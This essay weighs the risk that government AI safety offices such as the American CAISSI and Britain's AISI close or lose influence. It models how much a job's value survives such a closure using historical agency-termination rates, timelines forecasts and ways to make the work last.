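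The second of the three tests used for PSAC and OTA is whether the work changed a decision. The centre largely failed this test while it was still open and fully staffed. Keeping it in a Commerce Department laboratory kept it at a distance from politics but did not get its results to the people making decisions. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move. The explanation is self-serving, but it fits what happened over Mythos.

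Critics worry that officials could soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. The centre was never very independent, since the president can fire the secretary who runs its department. The White House had already removed one director and stopped the reports while the centre was still fully inside Commerce, so the move may add less political control than it seems to. But it would make it easier for an official to stop an unwelcome result before anyone outside the White House knows it exists.

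PSAC's history gives limited support to both sides. Access to the president helped its pesticides panel under Kennedy but did little for its missile defence panel under Nixon. Access helps a great deal when a president wants to hear the answer. The administration's treatment of Burns and of the published reports suggests that it wants technical help but also control over who gives it and who hears about it.

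Britain's example suggests that an office can have access to the head of government and still report publicly. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes findings about the leading developers' models. The White House could let CAISSI's staff brief the president's advisers first, then publish a summary once the developer has had time to fix any problems.

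## How much should fragility count against a government AI safety job?

A rough calculation suggests that fragility should lower the value of a job offer from CAISSI, or a similar office, by about 10% compared with an offer from another employer that could also fail, even though CAISSI lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish in 2026. The reduction should be much larger if nobody outside the office can use the work.

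### What people say about these jobs

It is unclear whether anyone has argued in print that people should refuse government AI safety jobs because the offices may close. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the high-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, comes closest. It lists "low job security, and high turnover" among the drawbacks but still recommends the path to people who suit it. It generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. That is also a reason for a junior analyst to worry about closure, since the office may close before the analyst has much influence.

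Another reason for caution is that government researchers often depend on access that belongs to the office, such as companies' confidential test results or regular meetings with ministers, and they lose it when the office closes. A university researcher who loses a grant can usually keep studying the same question. Findings about AI models also go out of date quickly, so even a well-kept archive would help less than OTA's did.

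Geoffrey Irving argues the opposite from experience. He left Google DeepMind to join AISI, the British institute, and became its chief scientist. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined partly because coordination on AI was "important and under-resourced". Two years later, as he prepared to leave, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that "now is an especially good time to be working in government" for many technical people. In his first few days at AISI, officials asked him to help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. More recently, other governments took an interest in AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model. People used this work immediately, so much of its value would remain if AISI closed next year.

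Irving also changed his mind about what kind of work AISI does. He had expected to give up technical research to advise policymakers. He now thinks some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some because it is a group of talented independent researchers. If AISI closed, the first kind of work would end, but the researchers could continue the second elsewhere. Irving is starting a non-profit to work on alignment, though he left AISI for family reasons, not because it was in trouble.

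Bloom, who leads a team at AISI, argues in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that if governments become willing to act on AI, it will matter a great deal whether they know which rules would work. If they stay unwilling, Bloom thinks AISI can still help by "making the good path easier" for companies, for instance by showing them that a safeguard fails. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, urges staff at AI companies to consider leaving for government work, partly because competition limits what the companies' own governance teams can achieve.

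Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government should keep the institute because replacing it would take "an awful lot of trouble". His point counts both for and against working there, because staff who are hard to replace do more good while the office is open, but the country also loses more if it closes.

Irving and Bloom were both recruiting for AISI, so they had a reason to emphasise its strengths. AISI also has far more money and publishes more than CAISI, so an American applicant should expect less from a similar job.

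### A simple model

Suppose a job does the same amount of good every year while the body is open. The closure rate, *h*, is the chance per year that the body closes or loses its ability to do its work. If *h* stays constant, the chance that the body is still working after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). Averaging that chance over a horizon of *T* years gives the share of the period for which we should expect the body to be working:

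*S* = (1 − *e*^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*).

Some of the value continues after the body closes, because officials still apply a rule it proposed or former staff use what they learned. The retained share, *r*, is the fraction of the job's yearly value that continues in this way. The job therefore delivers its full value for a share *S* of the period and a fraction *r* of it for the rest. Compared with the same job in a permanent body, it keeps

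*S* + *r*(1 − *S*) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*S*.

With a 15% closure rate and a ten-year horizon, *S* is 0.52, so the body operates for a little over five of the ten years on average. If nothing survives a closure, the job keeps 52% of its value. It keeps 76% if half the yearly value survives, and 90% if four-fifths does.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for an advisory body, and people are likely to overestimate it because the best-known cases are successes.

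The 76% needs to be compared with the same figure for the alternative job, because no employer is permanent. A non-profit can lose its main donor, and an AI company can dissolve a safety team. If the alternative employer has a closure rate of 8% and the same *r* of 0.5, the job there keeps 84% of its value. The government job keeps about 10% less than that, so if it would do at least 11% more good per year while it lasted, the risk of closure is not a reason to turn it down.

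The result depends heavily on *r*. If most of the government work is secret and only a fifth of its value would survive abolition, the job keeps 61% of its expected value, and the discount against the same alternative rises to 27%. The government job would then have to do about 37% more good per year than the alternative to be the better choice.

| Closure rate per year | Kept over 10 years, *r* = 0 | Kept over 10 years, *r* = 0.5 | Kept over 10 years, *r* = 0.8 | Kept over 3 years, *r* = 0.5 |
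|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 8% | 69% | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| 15% | 52% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 37% | 68% | 87% | 85% |

As with the alumni of PSAC and OTA, *r* includes only the improvement that the government job made to a person's work after the office closes.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* suggests that this improvement may be modest for senior people. It followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. The study can't show whether the same is true of junior staff.

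### How often do American agencies close?

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of government agencies favoured durable ones, because its sample left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies in the study had ended, which supported the view, once held by many political scientists, that agencies almost never close.

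Lewis instead followed agencies that the US government created from 1946 onwards. By the end of 1997, 251 of 426 had closed, which is 59%, though the article gives 62%. Dividing the closures by the agencies' combined lifetime of roughly 6,500 years gives a rate of nearly 4% a year. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) dropped agencies meant to be temporary and made some corrections, leaving 227 closures among 398 agencies and hardly changing the yearly rate. At 4%, a job with an *r* of 0.5 keeps 91% of its value over ten years.

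An office like CAISSI probably faces a higher risk than the average agency. Lewis estimated how several conditions affect the rate:

- Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those that the executive branch created by itself.
- An agency's risk rose by about 67% when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it opened.
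- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power.

CAISSI was not established by statute. It opened under Joe Biden, and in 2025 and 2026 it operated under a Republican president and a Republican Congress. About half of the agency-years in the data belong to agencies established by statute, so the others must have closed at about 5% a year. One-party government raises this rate to about 7.5%, and having a president from a different party than the one who opened the agency raises it further, to nearly 10%. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the three effects as independent and applies results from the last century to a very different office.

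On the same figures, the House bill to give the centre a basis in law matters to applicants. If a law cut the closure rate from 15% to 7.5%, a job with an *r* of 0.5 would keep 85% of its value over ten years instead of 76%. The real benefit might be smaller, because Congress may pass laws mainly for agencies that already have strong support, and OTA's law did not save it.

An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, the risk starts low, peaks about five years after the agency opens, and then mostly declines, though in some of their models the peak is closer to twelve years. They think this is because politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as scandals and failures, and wait for enough evidence because closing an agency is difficult and hard to reverse. CAISI turned three in November 2026, so the years when it is most likely to be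 closed may still be ahead.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They attribute this to the upfront cost of severance pay, moving the agency's programmes and winning over its supporters. This would not protect CAISSI much, since an office with a budget of about $10 million is cheap to close.

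Neither study's closure rate fits the model exactly. Both studies leave out bodies that only give advice, like PSAC, though they include OTA. They also count some reorganised agencies as closed even though the staff and part of the work continued, which pushes the rate up for this purpose. But they don't count agencies that stay open after losing their influence or most of their budget, which pushes it down. Carpenter and Lewis considered such cases rare and thought they often led to formal closure later.

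For CAISSI, losing influence is a more immediate danger than abolition. Transformer judged in July that the centre was not under threat but had been "sidelined". PSAC was also sidelined before it was abolished in 1973. Since *h* is meant to include this kind of loss, it should be higher than the 10% that Lewis's figures suggest. For CAISSI, 15% seems a reasonable guess, but 8% or 25% would also be defensible. With an *r* of 0.5, the share the job keeps over ten years is 84% if *h* is 8% and 68% if *h* is 25%, so the choice of *h* matters, but less than many applicants might fear.

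### Where a constant rate misleads

In the model, a body is either fully working or closed, but a real office can lose part of its usefulness and stay that way for years. If limits on publishing remove a third of a job's value from the first day, the job keeps only about half of its full value over ten years, even before any reduction in *r*. An applicant should therefore probably spend more time finding out what the office can do now than estimating when it might close.

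The formula can also exaggerate the loss, because an office is more likely to survive in the futures where it is most useful. In Bloom's two futures, suppose there is a 30% chance that the government becomes serious about AI safety. If it does, the job does three times as much good and the closure rate is 5% instead of 20%. The average closure rate is then 15.5%, and by the formula a job with an *r* of zero would keep 51% of its value over ten years. Calculating the two futures separately gives 63%, because more than half of the good happens in the future where the office is less likely to close.

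This would not help if the office were most valuable under a hostile government. Officials who ignore a danger may most need to hear about it, and may also be the most likely to close the office that warns them. Bloom's reasoning is more convincing for staff who advise ministers than for staff who find flaws in companies' models, since the companies can fix those flaws whatever ministers think.

An office can also grow, which the model ignores. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident could create a lot of interest in "suddenly beefing up" the American centre. Policy can change quickly after a shock. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* notes that Congress greatly expanded government surveillance about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into important advisers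 almost overnight. People who already have the knowledge and contacts can act at such moments, when it may be too late to start learning.

A one in five chance of an expansion that doubled the job's value would add as much as 20% to its expected value, more than the 10% discount for fragility. But nobody knows the real chance, and people who want a job can easily persuade themselves that an expansion is coming.

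### When the important years are close

The ten-year horizon may be much too long for AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Most of the simple trends they extended gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

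Their forecasts have changed quickly. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The dates could move again in either direction, so it makes sense to try more than one value of *T*.

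Over three years, with a closure rate of 15% and an *r* of 0.5, a government job keeps 90% of its value, a discount of 10%. A job at the alternative employer, with a closure rate of 8%, keeps 94%, so the government job's discount relative to it is about 4%. Closure matters less if timelines are short, because it has less time to happen. Over one year, the government job keeps 96% of its value.

The next president takes office in January 2029. If the most important decisions come in 2027 and 2028, a hostile new administration would arrive too late to do much damage to the office's work on those decisions. The threat in those years comes from the present administration, which an applicant can observe before accepting the job.

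Delay matters much more over a three-year horizon. OTA's admirers praise a report that came 17 years before Congress banned genetic discrimination. A report that took that long to have an effect would be worth nothing within three years. Even a normal OTA assessment took up to two years, which could leave only one year to use it. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw in the first month and the company fixes it a week later, the fix provides nearly three years of benefit.

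So *r* may itself be lower over a short horizon, because advice that officials rediscover after it ends doesn't count. The work that still counts is mostly work that somebody is already using when the office closes, such as a test, a safeguard or a rule. A researcher who prefers long studies should probably use a lower *r* at three years than at ten, while someone who tests models before their release could use the same *r* for both.

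According to 80,000 Hours, applicants to federal agencies often wait months to be hired, and a security clearance can take more than a year. Someone with a three-year horizon would lose a quarter of it to a nine-month wait, which is more than they would lose to the risk of closure. For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships that place them in government quickly, shorter degrees, and jobs with members of Congress, which often require only a bachelor's degree.

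Even if the short forecasts are right, the work could still matter after 2028. Governments will still need people who can test AI systems and explain the results, and perhaps more of them than before. A testing rule that Congress adopts in 2027 could apply to every powerful system that companies build afterwards, which would make it worth more than its first three years suggest. But the rule has to be in place before the systems are built, so this argument too favours people who can get something adopted soon.

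### How to make more of the work last

Staff have little control over *h*, which depends mainly on presidents, ministers and legislators, but much more over *r*. With a 15% closure rate and a ten-year horizon, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much value as cutting the closure rate from 15% to about 11%.

Frequent publication limits how much finished work an office can be ordered to withhold. An order to stop publishing holds back about a month of work if the office releases its findings monthly, but could hold back a year's worth if it saves them for an annual report. Before accepting a job, an applicant can ask what the office has released in the past year, who has to approve it, and how long approval takes. Where details are dangerous, staff can write a separate public account of the general weakness and how to test for it. They should do this while they still have permission, because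 a later order may bar all publication.

**Another team should be able to repeat a test without asking the person who designed it.** That team needs the code, the scoring rules, and a note of what went wrong in earlier attempts. The best check is to ask a colleague at another institution to repeat the test using only these materials. Some test questions have to stay secret because developers could train a model on the answers if the questions were public. An office can give those questions to a trusted partner, such as another country's institute, so that they aren't lost if the office closes.

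**Getting several institutions to use the work makes it more likely to last.** If each user of a method has a 15% chance of abandoning it each year, a single user has a 44% chance of still using it after five years. With three users who decide independently, the chance that at least one still uses it is 83%. Real institutions are not fully independent, because they may share funding or copy each other's decisions, so a method is safer in a government office, a company and a university than in three offices of the same department. Users abroad also help, though they can't fully replace an American office that has access to American developers.

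**It helps to learn things that are useful elsewhere.** Many employers can use someone who designs experiments, explains technical results or runs projects well, but few need someone who knows how one department approves a memo. For an early job, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whom you would meet, what you would learn, which skills you would develop and how other employers would regard the experience. It also warns that a close association with one party can rule people out of some jobs when the other party is in power. A civil service post usually carries less of this risk than a political appointment.

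These steps can delay urgent work. A tester with a week to warn a company about a flaw should not spend it writing instructions for other laboratories. Persuading foreign institutes to adopt a method also takes time away from testing. If the important years are close, it is probably best to deal with the urgent problem first and write up the method soon afterwards, before moving on to the next model.

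Staff should also consider whether their work deserves to last. 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance careers, partly because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. A high *r* makes a mistake worse, as the long Medicare ban showed. A rule about AI testing should therefore have an early review date, since the systems it covers will change within months.

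### Personal costs

The model measures only how much good a job does, but the person who takes it also bears some of the risk. If a government job pays $200,000 a year less than an AI company would, the researcher gives up $600,000 over three years. Any part of that money they would have donated is also a loss to other people. If the office closes, they may spend months without a salary, which some people can afford much more easily than others.

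Government work can also restrict what people say. A researcher who can't publish may find it harder to get an academic job later, and a former official may be unable to describe their best work to a new employer. Bloom notes that AISI's staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest. This helps outsiders trust their findings, but it may require some people to give up shares or paid work. 80,000 Hours adds that long hours and frequent changes of colleagues and bosses can lead to burnout.

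Some of these drawbacks are negotiable. For example, a university may grant a professor two years' leave, which would remove much of the financial risk of a closure. Before joining, someone without that option might want several months of savings and a written answer about what they could publish after leaving.
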